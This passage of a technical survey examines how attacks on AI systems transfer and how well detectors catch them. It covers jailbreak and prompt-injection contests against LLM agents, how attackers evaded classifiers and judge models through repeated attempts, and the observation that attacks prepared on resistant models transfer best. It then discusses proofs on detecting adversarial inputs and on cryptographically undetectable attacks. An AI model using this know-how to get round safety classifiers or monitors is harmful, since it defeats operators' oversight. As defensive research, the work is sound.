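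None of these tests separates transferred attacks from attacks developed on the target. The participants worked on the protected system, saw whether each attempt succeeded and tried again. Someone who prepares a prompt elsewhere and sends it once has a much harder task, so the tests probably overstate that attacker's chance of success. The one hint about ready-made attacks comes from Sharma and colleagues, who note that well-known public jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers, were absent from the successful attacks on the prototype. They don't say how many participants tried them.

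### The same attacks on many models

Contest organisers can measure transfer directly by rerunning attacks that worked on one model against others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (language models that can use tools such as email or a database) to break their operators' rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, across 22 models. The organisers then ran 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Agents broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after a single attempt, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models.

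*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up in which 8,648 of 272,000 attempts on 13 models succeeded. Here the attacks were prompt injections, and to succeed they also had to leave no sign in the agent's reply. The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. These attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant.

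These figures include attacks rerun on the model they had originally beaten, which matters most for Claude Opus 4.5. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the set, worked on Opus. The set included 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus, and at least half of those worked again, so attacks that had originally beaten other models succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time. Participants could also switch between models during the contest and reuse what worked, so some attacks had probably already been tried on several models. The 16% success rate against Gemini 3 Pro is a cleaner measure of transfer because that model was not in the contest.

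Attacks that had beaten more resistant models transferred more often. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The 2025 contest and Du and colleagues' tests of optimised suffixes showed the same pattern. An attacker who can choose where to prepare an attack would therefore do better to use a resistant model, and a detector tested only on attacks from weak models has not been tested on the attacks most likely to transfer.

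Attacks transferred much less in a third contest. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took 4,371 attacks that people had written against a live payment agent and replayed them on 14 newer models. In the scenarios where the rules allowed payments only to certain recipients, 2,809 attacks led to 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs. When the models received the attacker's whole series of messages, 73 attacks worked on at least one model, 33 of them on only one, and none on more than five. Based on these counts, an attack that worked on one model worked on any given other model about one time in ten. That estimate depends on few attackers, since almost half of the forbidden payments came from a single session.

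Uchibeke's replays also provide rare evidence of how commercial input filters handle attacks written for another system. The companies' filters blocked 582 runs before the prompt reached the model. Of these, 538 were for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 3% of the runs planned for that model. This rate is a poor measure of detection, because most of the attacks would have failed anyway and a filter built to catch other dangers is unlikely to flag a request for a bank transfer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's published safeguards start with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and use a second classifier that needs more compute only if it does.

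Uchibeke's company sells a different kind of safeguard, which checks each payment against the rules before it goes through, without examining the prompt. With that check, none of the 69,297 comparable runs produced a forbidden payment. When the rules for an action are this clear, an operator may not need to recognise the attack.

### A contest with live detectors

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest in which attackers tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. They had to get past detectors as well as mislead the model. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. They knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked. The defences included a classifier that Microsoft sells, a detector that reads a language model's hidden states, and another language model acting as a judge.

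In the first phase, about 24,400 submissions made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted, or would have without detection. The defences flagged about 21,400 of these, or 88%. Persistence greatly helped the rest get through. Teams that eventually beat the Microsoft classifier failed 89 times on average before succeeding, and those that beat the judge failed 506 times. An attacker who sends a single prepared email can't learn from failed attempts in this way.

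The organisers then strengthened the defences and began a second phase about five weeks after the first ended. They later ran old and new detectors on the attacks from both phases that had triggered the email tool, using thresholds that produced no false alarms on a synthetic set of ordinary emails.

| Detector | First-phase attacks flagged | Second-phase attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
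| Microsoft classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Hidden states of Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Hidden states of Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Updating the Microsoft classifier raised its detection rate by six or seven percentage points in each phase. But the updated version still caught a smaller share of the second-phase attacks than the original had caught of the first-phase attacks, because the second-phase attacks were much harder for it to detect. The hidden-state detectors did better on the second-phase attacks than on the first-phase ones, so attackers who learn to evade one kind of detector may become easier for another kind to catch.

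These detection rates are for attacks that had an effect, and most studies of transfer report no such rates. However, the attacks were developed on the target. Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not taken part, and the attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. They do not report how many of these successful transfers each detector flagged. They have released the attacks with each detector's results, so other researchers could work this out by rerunning the attacks on new models.

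### Attacks that people copy

The replays on newer models also show what someone could achieve by copying an old attack word for word. Attackers can adapt many attacks to a new purpose with little change. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, one participant's 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Copied attacks should be the easiest to detect, because a defender who has seen the text can block it with a simple list. For the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers added a list that blocked first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. No submission in that phase succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say how much of this was due to the list, because they had also changed the detectors, the assistant's instructions and how it cleaned incoming text.

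A list or an updated classifier is still a per-input detector, and it can catch a copied attack the first time a particular sender tries it, provided someone else has already reported it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced in May 2025 that the company would accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums, if the jailbreaks elicit information related to biological threats.

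The value of these reports depends on how fast the defender acts on them. In its account of the public demonstration, Anthropic says that on a real service it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, so that week doesn't show how fast it would update them or how many copied attacks an update would stop.

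### Laboratory attackers and real ones

The attackers in the contests were real people, but most research on transfer simulates the attacker. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose parameters the attacker does not have, and sorted them by what each assumes about the attacker. Among attacks that never query the target, the most studied group assumes the attacker has a surrogate model trained on the same data as the target or very similar data.

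Real attackers rarely have the data used to train the target model. Suya and colleagues think the most relevant practical case is an attacker with many pictures somewhat similar to that data, for example from the internet, and they found no attack designed for this case. They cite evidence that removing the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's can greatly reduce attack success. Published transfer rates may therefore be too high for attacks on a company's private model. They are more realistic where the target's developer used public data or started from a public model.

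Laboratory tests can also underestimate attackers. Researchers often compare transferred attacks after the same number of steps, but a real attacker cares about the time available. Suya and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded considerably more often when given the full time. An attacker preparing a single picture offline can usually take that long.

Similar assumptions affect tests of detectors. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, prepared attacks on several networks but used only CIFAR-10. An attack from a surrogate trained on other images would probably succeed less often and might leave different traces.

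The ranking of attacks can change when the target model is unknown. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which the organisers first scored attacks on known models and then added a hidden one. The first-place team fell to fifth in the final ranking, and the eighteenth-place team rose to second. Eligibility checks and changes to teams' methods between phases caused some of this movement. Still, testing a detector on the attack that does best against a known model may miss the attack that transfers best.

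### Attacks that nobody counts

An operator can count the inputs that a detector flags, but not the attacks it misses, because these look like any other query in the records. Suppose a service flags 500 of its million daily queries, and reviewers find that 95 of these are attacks. The detector caught 95% of attacks if there were 100 that day, but only 9.5% if there were 1,000, and the operator can't tell which from the flags. If the number of flagged attacks later falls, attackers may have given up or may have found a way past the detector.

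Paid testing reveals only the missed attacks that participants find and choose to report. For the third design in the table of Anthropic's systems, the paid programme found no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's results alone would have made the design look more robust than it was.

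Operators can't practically find missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of unflagged queries, because successful attacks are too rare. If a million queries include 100 attacks and the detector catches 95% of them, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 unflagged queries to find one missed attack, and might not recognise it. Sending known attacks through the live system takes much less work and gives a true detection rate, but only for attacks the operator already has.

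## Proof that detecting small changes is about as hard as classifying them correctly

Tests against particular attacks don't show whether a better attack would evade the detector, but a mathematical proof can cover every input within a given distance of an ordinary picture. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands all such inputs can be turned into a classifier that withstands all inputs within half that distance. Researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, so a strong claim about a detector deserves as much doubt as the matching claim about a classifier.

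### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one function f, which returns either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. For a picture x with correct label y, this defence succeeds only if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version x̂ within distance ε, either returns y or rejects. The robust risk with detection is the share of pictures on which it fails:

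R(f, ε) = E [ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ].

Here E is the average over pictures, d is the distance, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, a picture counts as a failure if even one altered version gets through. Rejecting the unaltered picture also counts as a failure, so a detector that flags everything has a risk of 100%.

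Robust accuracy with detection is 1 − R. A plain classifier cannot reject inputs, so its robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which it correctly labels every version within ε.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a defence succeeds on a picture x against all changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that labels x correctly after any change of up to 4 levels. The classifier first runs the defence on the altered picture x̂ and returns the defence's label if it gives one. If the defence rejects x̂, the classifier searches the pictures within 4 levels of x̂ for one that the defence accepts, and returns the defence's label for that picture.

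The copied label is always correct. The defence correctly labels every picture it accepts within 8 levels of x, and x̂ is at most 4 levels from x. If the defence accepts x̂, its label is therefore correct. If the defence rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted picture within 4 levels of x̂, because x itself is one. The search may find a different accepted picture x′ first, but x′ is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from x, so its label is also correct.

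The same steps work for any ε, so the new classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the defence's robust risk with detection at ε. The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the defence on unaltered pictures.

Engineers use the same reasoning for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets 011 knows something went wrong, whether one bit or two flipped. If at most one flipped, the receiver can also repair the message, because 111 is the only valid message one flip away. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's proof, ordinary pictures correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes to flipped bits.

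The search makes the classifier far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each with up to nine options within 4 levels of its original, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to search. Following gradients might find an accepted picture sooner, but no known method guarantees finding one in a reasonable time for a neural network.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust to changes of ε/2, Tramèr builds a detector that is robust to changes of ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives any other picture within ε/2 of it a different label.

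Suppose the classifier is robust within 4 levels of x, and an attacker moves x by 8 levels to x̂, which the classifier mislabels. The picture halfway between them is within 4 levels of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within 4 levels of x̂, so the detector finds two different labels near x̂ and rejects it.

This detector loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures because it also rejects those that lie too close to a boundary between classes. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures equals the classifier's robust accuracy, so if the classifier is robust on 75% of pictures, the detector would reject or mislabel a quarter of the unaltered ones.

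### Checking published claims

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% against changes of up to 4/255. The other is a detector, which can also reject inputs, with a claimed 90% against changes of up to 8/255. The theorem shows that the detector can be converted into the classifier, so the two claims are equivalent apart from speed. Yet experts in 2022 would have doubted the classifier, because the best one trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The detector sounds more plausible because many researchers assumed that detection was easier.

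Robust classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose latest CIFAR-10 entries are from 2024. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8 levels. Its accuracy at 4 levels must lie between these figures, so 90% is no longer clearly unattainable. To reach 90%, though, the model would have to lose less than 4 percentage points over the first 4 levels and almost 15 over the next 4.

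Papers on detectors seldom report the robust risk with detection. Tramèr therefore works out an upper limit from three figures that they do report:

R ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + share of ordinary pictures misclassified.

Adding the error rates assumes the worst case, in which each kind of error falls on different pictures. For example, Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a Euclidean distance of up to 4. The classifier mislabelled 5% of ordinary pictures, and the detector missed at most 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 20% of ordinary pictures. These add up to 44%, so the robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The theorem then gives a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, while the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. He concludes that a stronger attack could probably break the detector,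 even though Raghuram and colleagues had adapted their attack to it.

Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, leaving out papers that gave only an AUC, because no such limit can be derived from an AUC alone. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 results: a detector by Ma and Liu that checks whether a network's internal activity follows its normal patterns, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, and a statistical test by Roth and colleagues. The last column adds limits derived from Bunzel's figures, using the fact that robust accuracy cannot rise as the distance grows.

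| Detector | Attack size (levels) | Implied classifier accuracy at half that size | Best classifier in 2022 | Best on the leaderboard in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | 4 | at least 96% | 85% | at most 95.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20 | at least 81% | 59% | at most 75.3% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8 | at least 66% | 79% | at least 75.3% |

Ma and Liu's results imply a higher accuracy under attack than any robust classifier on the leaderboard achieves on unaltered pictures. The claim for the Mahalanobis detector also still exceeds what robust classifiers achieve, although the 2026 column includes models trained on extra data and the 2022 column does not. Roth and colleagues' test is one of the two exceptions, but that doesn't show that it works, because a detector can fail completely even if the claims made for it are plausible.

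Nine of the 12 detectors beat the best classifier by more than ten percentage points in at least one test. They include LID (99% against 72% on handwritten digits) and feature squeezing (67% against 54% on ImageNet). For the other three, including Feinman and colleagues' detector, the gap was seven points or less, which is weak reason to doubt their results.

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr reads their results as estimates of the worst case, as a claim of general robustness requires. The measured rates may be accurate for the attacks the researchers ran, but later attacks broke several of the detectors.

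*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) pairs a detector with an adversarially trained classifier and reports a robust accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, against a fully informed attacker and at a false positive rate of 5%. This figure covers only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and it leaves out false alarms. If the classifier were right on 85% of ordinary pictures, subtracting 5 points for false alarms and about 6 for successful attacks would give a limit of about 74%. By the theorem, that corresponds to a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at 4 levels, which the best classifiers already exceed.

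### Whether slow classifiers are easier to build

The theorem only guarantees a very slow classifier. If slow robust classifiers were much easier to build than fast ones, a strong detector would imply nothing surprising.

Tramèr doubts that more computation alone would make classifiers much more robust, because data seems to limit today's classifiers more than computation does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures but does much worse on new ones. For a simple artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification needs more training data, however much computation is available. The classifier in Tramèr's theorem gets no extra data. It uses a finished detector and does its extra computation only when a picture arrives, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

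This is evidence rather than proof, and Tramèr admits that he does not know the answer. For some tasks the answer is known, and it is the opposite of what this evidence suggests. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes after seeing the input does better than any defender who has a similar training budget but fixes the model in advance. However, these tasks are artificial and allow many valid answers for an input, whereas a picture in a classification task has one correct label.

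In practice, extra computation at test time has helped image classifiers little. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the defences of this kind improved on fixed models and all took more computation to run. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had more success with a method that adapts the classifier to the test pictures and then, as in the converse theorem, rejects those near a boundary between classes. It reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, when the best earlier figure was 66.6%. However, it needs all the test pictures together, so it isn't a per-input detector, and the best model on the leaderboard now does slightly better without rejecting anything. The objection therefore has little support so far for image classification, though nobody has ruled it out.

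### Detectors that come with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that it withstands every change up to a stated size, so a better attack within that size can't lower its guaranteed accuracy. Tramèr compares two certified defences for CIFAR-10, a classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues and a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, and the results match the theorem's factor of two almost exactly. The classifier guarantees 39% robust accuracy at 4 levels, and the detector guarantees 37% at 8. When both distances double, the classifier guarantees 33% and the detector 32%.

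Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector has one extra output class for rejected pictures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several such classes, with a training method that stops the network from neglecting some of them. The paper reports a better balance between accuracy on ordinary pictures and guaranteed robustness.

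Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, avoid the slow search by using the classifier's margin q, the lead of its top score over the next. Suppose that moving a picture by a Euclidean distance of ε can change the list of scores by at most Lε. An attacker must first use up the correct label's lead and then build a lead for a wrong label, all within the same distance. For a successful attack x̂ on a picture x, this gives

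q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x).

The detector doesn't have access to q(x), but q(x) cannot be negative, so flagging every picture with a margin below √2 · L · ε catches every successful attack of that size. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker made the picture, so it covers transferred attacks too. However, the detector raises many false alarms. On a CIFAR-10 network built so that L = 1, it wrongly flagged 10.5% of ordinary pictures at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. Within a distance of 0.1, an attacker who works with ordinary image files can change at most 650 of the 3,072 colour values by one level each. Changing every value by 4 levels, a modest limit in studies of transfer, gives a distance of about 0.87. A detector set to cover that distance would wrongly flag most ordinary pictures.

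Even these rates may be too low. Zhang and colleagues compare their rule with one that flags any picture whose label is not guaranteed to stay the same within distance ε, and they report 59% false positives for that rule at ε = 0.3. The paper's formulas imply that the two rules should flag the same pictures.

For standard networks, L is unknown or too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each picture. On one standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector using these estimates caught every successful attack they tried at ε = 0.1, about three-quarters of them with a formal guarantee, but it also flagged about 30% of ordinary pictures. At ε = 0.5, it flagged 93.6% of ordinary pictures. When they trained the network adversarially, that fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Making the classifier more robust made detection easier, as the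 converse theorem would suggest.

### One altered picture or the worst one

Robust risk with detection depends on the worst picture within ε of the original. An attacker who relies on transfer sends one picture, which may not be the worst one. A detector can therefore have a very high robust risk and still catch nearly all transferred attacks.

The proof shows why the theorem does not limit the detection of transferred attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attacks that transfer from ten surrogates. The proof's construction would turn it into a robust classifier by giving each rejected picture the label of any accepted picture nearby. But the test did not cover those neighbours, since none of the ten surrogates produced them. Some may have wrong labels, and then the construction fails. The detector may therefore catch 99% of these attacks without implying a breakthrough in robust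 classification.

Yun and colleagues' results show how much the two cases can differ. They tested their defence with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and a false positive rate of 5%, against two attackers who could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The first sent the classifier 1,000 queries and ignored the detector. The defence stopped this attack, or still labelled the picture correctly, 97.6% of the time. The second knew all the parameters and attacked the classifier and the detector together, and the defence succeeded only 21% to 23% of the time. The query attack ignored the detector as a transferred attack would, though it wasn't transferred from another model.

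Classifiers show the same gap. PubDef resists attacks transferred from public models well, but not attacks from someone who has its parameters. Transferred attacks are thus easier to resist than worst-case attacks, with or without a detector, and the theorem does not show whether detection or robust classification resists them better.

Given the theorem, no promise to catch transferred attacks from every possible surrogate is believable at present. Some surrogate could lead an attacker to almost any altered picture that misleads the target, so such a promise is a claim about the worst case. At the limit of 16 levels common in studies of transfer, 95% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 8 levels, where the best on the leaderboard reaches 75.28%. An attacker who knows the detector and has a good surrogate also comes closer to finding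 the worst picture than one who runs published code.

The theorem does not cover some transferred attacks, because its proof adds up distances. Tramèr points out that this fails for adversarial patches. A patch covers one connected part of a picture and is measured by its area, so two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size.

The proof is harder to apply to prompts. One could measure distance by the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, and these distances do add up. But the proof also requires all prompts within the chosen distance to share one correct label, and changing 20 words can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. An attacker can also write an entirely new prompt that isn't close to any ordinary one. Gluch and colleagues study attackers who may submit any input, and note that Tramèr's theorem does not apply to such attackers.

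## Proofs about attacks that no limited defender can detect

When a task is simple enough, a defender who may refuse to answer can limit the damage from any attacker, however powerful, even if the attacker may submit any input and not just a slightly altered one. For other tasks, researchers have constructed inputs that mislead every defender below a certain level of computing power, and that no such defender can detect.

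### Simple tasks

Suppose a classifier has to label the numbers from 0 to 999 as low or high without knowing where the dividing line is. In its training data, the largest number labelled low is 412 and the smallest labelled high is 417. The line must lie between them, so the classifier can flag 413 to 416 and label every other number with certainty. Gluch and colleagues use thresholds like this as an example of a task with a strong defence. The defence is a per-input detector that flags every input on which the classifier errs, however much computing power the attacker has. Here it wrongly flags at most 0.4% of the numbers.

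The general rule is to flag an input if the training data allows either label. Whether this works depends on how varied the possible labelling functions are, which researchers measure by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every combination. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because they can't label a smaller number high and a larger one low. Intervals, which label numbers high only between two limits, have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label any two numbers in all four ways but can't label three increasing numbers high, low, high.

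The rule fails even for intervals. If the true interval is short, the training data may contain no number inside it. Any number missing from the training data could then be in the interval, so the rule would flag every such number. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that a defender who follows this rule may reject every test input even when nobody is attacking.

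In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) solve the problem by letting the defender look at many unlabelled test inputs together. In the interval example, the defender counts the test inputs in each gap between neighbouring training examples. It rejects all the inputs in any gap that holds more than k of them and answers "low" for the rest. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the defender makes at most k errors.

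Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to any set of functions with a bounded VC dimension. It trains a classifier h, then searches for another function that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees on many of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such function remains. The correct function also agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the search could not have stopped.

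With n training examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of d, let

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron answers at most a fraction ε of the test inputs wrongly, and at most a fraction ε of the test inputs are unaltered ones that it rejects. This holds even if the attacker knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm. For intervals, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, ε is about 7.6%. For a set of functions with a VC dimension of one million, the defender would need about seven billion training examples, and as many test inputs, to bring ε below 10%.

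The guarantee limits the share of errors in the whole batch. At 7.6%, that is about 760 of 10,000 inputs, so an attacker who sends fewer might get all of them through. In the interval example, a single adversarial number alone in its gap goes undetected. Kalai and Kanade later tightened the result by giving each refusal a fixed penalty, lower than that for an error. The average penalty then exceeds that of refusing exactly the altered inputs by at most (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n. For the same interval task, this excess is about 0.64%, which still allows 64 errors.

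Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of functions, even a cleverer algorithm would need a number of test inputs that grows in proportion to d/ε². They illustrate the need for a batch with handwritten letters. Half of their test set consisted of one misclassified example of each letter, repeated 3,000 times with a barely visible change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, a network that decides separately on each input whether to answer, had an error rate of 76.78% on the adversarial test. This figure must refer mainly to the copies, because SelectiveNet got only 0.02% of ordinary letters wrong. A simple version of the batch method, which trains a second classifier to tell the test batch from the training data, reached low error while rejecting few ordinary letters. Each copy looked like a normal letter and only the number of copies was suspicious, so this kind of defence would have no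 such signal if someone sent a single transferred attack.

### Fooling every defender at once

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, define a much stronger kind of transferable attack than laboratory tests measure. It has to work against every defender within a given computing limit, including those that nobody has built yet. The first author, who signs later papers as Gluch, refined the definition with Shafi Goldwasser and Anastasiia Struss. In its newer form, for a single input, the attacker produces x while nature produces z, and every defender B within the limit must satisfy

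Pr[B answers x wrongly] ≥ c and |Pr[B flags x] − Pr[B flags z]| < s.

The attack is strong if c is large and s is close to zero. The defender is limited in circuit size, which is the number of logic gates and corresponds roughly to running time.

An attacker can easily meet either condition alone. It can make every defender err by sending an input that never occurs naturally and whose correct label is too hard to work out, but a defender would flag that input at once. It can go unnoticed by forwarding an ordinary input, but the defender will answer it correctly. Meeting both conditions is difficult because the attacker must find inputs that are hard to answer and look normal to everyone who might check them.

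Gluch and colleagues give an example based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The encryption is randomised, so without the secret key nobody can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. Each natural input has three parts: the public key, a bit y that anyone can read, and an encryption of y. The correct label is whatever the encrypted part decrypts to. On natural inputs, a classifier can always be right by copying the readable bit.

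The attacker picks two bits at random, leaves one readable and encrypts the other. Half of the time the bits match and the input is no different from a natural one; otherwise, the readable bit is the wrong answer. A defender who copies the readable bit therefore errs on half of the attacker's inputs. No efficient defender can do noticeably better, or tell whether the two bits match, since either would require reading the encrypted bit without the key. The attack thus achieves a c of almost one half and an s of almost zero, and it requires little more computation than one encryption.

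Any yes-or-no task can be modified in the same way. Suppose every photograph in a cat-or-dog task comes with an encrypted bit, which is always 0 in natural data, and the correct label flips if the bit is 1. The natural photographs keep their labels, so the task is as easy to learn as before. If an attacker attaches an encryption of a random bit to an ordinary photograph, no efficient defender can do better than guess the label. But this weakness comes entirely from the added bit, and the attacker leaves the photograph itself unchanged.

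The original example by Głuch and colleagues looks more like an ordinary adversarial attack. The inputs are points on a circle, and a straight line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the points are encrypted with a scheme that lets a model compute on them without decrypting them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, then encrypts a point close to it. A defender can still compute an answer, but can't tell that this point is unusually hard to classify.

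This attack succeeds much less often. In the paper's rough calculation, if the attacker can learn the line to within 1% error, a defender limited to about the square of the attacker's computing power errs on 0.1% of natural inputs and about 5% of the attacker's inputs. An attack can therefore meet the formal definition of fooling every defender and still fail about 95% of the time.

Głuch and colleagues also prove that such attacks can't exist for easy tasks. The attacker's inputs must come from a different distribution than natural inputs, or defenders would do equally well on both, but no limited defender can tell the two apart. Cryptographers use pairs of distributions like this as a building block for encryption, so a task with a transferable attack must contain a problem hard enough to serve much the same purpose.

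### A watermark, a defence or an attack

The main theorem by Głuch and colleagues covers every yes-or-no classification task that a party with a given amount of computing power can learn, including tasks that are neither as simple as thresholds nor deliberately built around encryption. Every such task has a defence, a transferable attack or a watermark, and may have more than one.

A watermark here is a way to prove who trained a model. The owner publishes the model and keeps a secret set of test questions that look like natural inputs. Someone who copied the model and has little computing power will get many of the questions wrong, while someone who spent enough computation to train a separate model can get them right. The questions are in effect adversarial examples for the published model, and the copier can't recognise them or correct the model's answers to them.

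Gluch and colleagues later showed that the watermark is unnecessary if one side has a large enough advantage in computing power. Let S be the stronger side's computing power, and suppose the task is learnable with somewhat less than √S. Then there is either an attack of size about S that works against all defenders much smaller than √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands all attackers much smaller than √S. If S is a trillion gates, for example, √S is a million.

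The proof treats the conflict as a game in which the attacker chooses a circuit that produces inputs and the defender chooses one that labels and flags them. The defender scores points for correct labels and for telling the attacker's inputs from natural ones. Each circuit has roughly √S gates. By a classical theorem, each side has a best strategy, which may be to choose at random among many circuits. A mixture of about √S circuits comes close to this strategy. A single circuit that contains the whole mixture has about √S × √S = S gates, which explains the quadratic gap.

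If the attacker wins the game, the mixture is a transferable attack, which resembles the practical method of preparing an attack on several surrogate models at once. If the defender wins, the mixture becomes part of a detector. The defender publishes an ordinary classifier and secretly tosses a coin to choose between two rules. One flags whatever the mixture flags, and the other flags any input that the mixture and the published classifier label differently.

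"Defence" has a weaker meaning in this theorem than it does elsewhere. For one setting that Gluch and colleagues work out, the theorem guarantees that either an attack or a defence exists. The attack would make every limited defender err at least 10% of the time, while changing how often the defender raises a flag by less than one percentage point. Against the defence, each attacker would either cause errors less than 25% of the time or change the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. A detector that flags 1% of natural inputs and 1.005% of adversarial ones would meet the flag-rate condition, but an operator would need roughly 16 million adversarial inputs to distinguish that difference from chance.

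The earlier theorem was weaker still. Gluch and colleagues convert it into the same two-way form, and at the same 10% error rate it allows the flag rates for attacks and natural inputs to differ by 80 percentage points. Most detectors could easily catch an attack with a difference that large.

### Computing after the input arrives

The coin-toss detector relies on each input having one correct label, so that if two models disagree, one of them must be wrong. When a task has many valid answers, such as writing a reply, two models can disagree and both be right. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

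The task uses a long calculation that nobody can speed up by running parts of it in parallel. Each question gives the state of the calculation after some number of steps, ℓ, with a short proof that the state is genuine. A valid answer is any genuine state at least √ℓ steps later, also with a proof. Half of the questions are encrypted in a way that hides ℓ but still lets a model compute on them.

Suppose the defender has calculated the first million steps during training and stored intermediate states in a fixed model. Natural questions have small values of ℓ, so the model answers almost all of them correctly. An attacker who has the model asks it an early question and repeatedly feeds each answer back as the next question. Each answer advances by √ℓ steps, so after about 2,000 rounds the attacker reaches a question that the model can't answer, near the end of the stored calculation. The attacker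 encrypts this question before sending it, so the defender can't see that ℓ is unusually large and can't distinguish the question from a natural one. To match the natural mix, the attacker sends an ordinary unencrypted question half the time.

A defender that is allowed to compute after receiving the question doesn't need to detect the attack, because it can answer the question. It starts from the state supplied in the question and runs the calculation for another 1,000 steps, on encrypted data if necessary. Asking about a much later state wouldn't help the attacker, who would have to compute every earlier step to produce that state.

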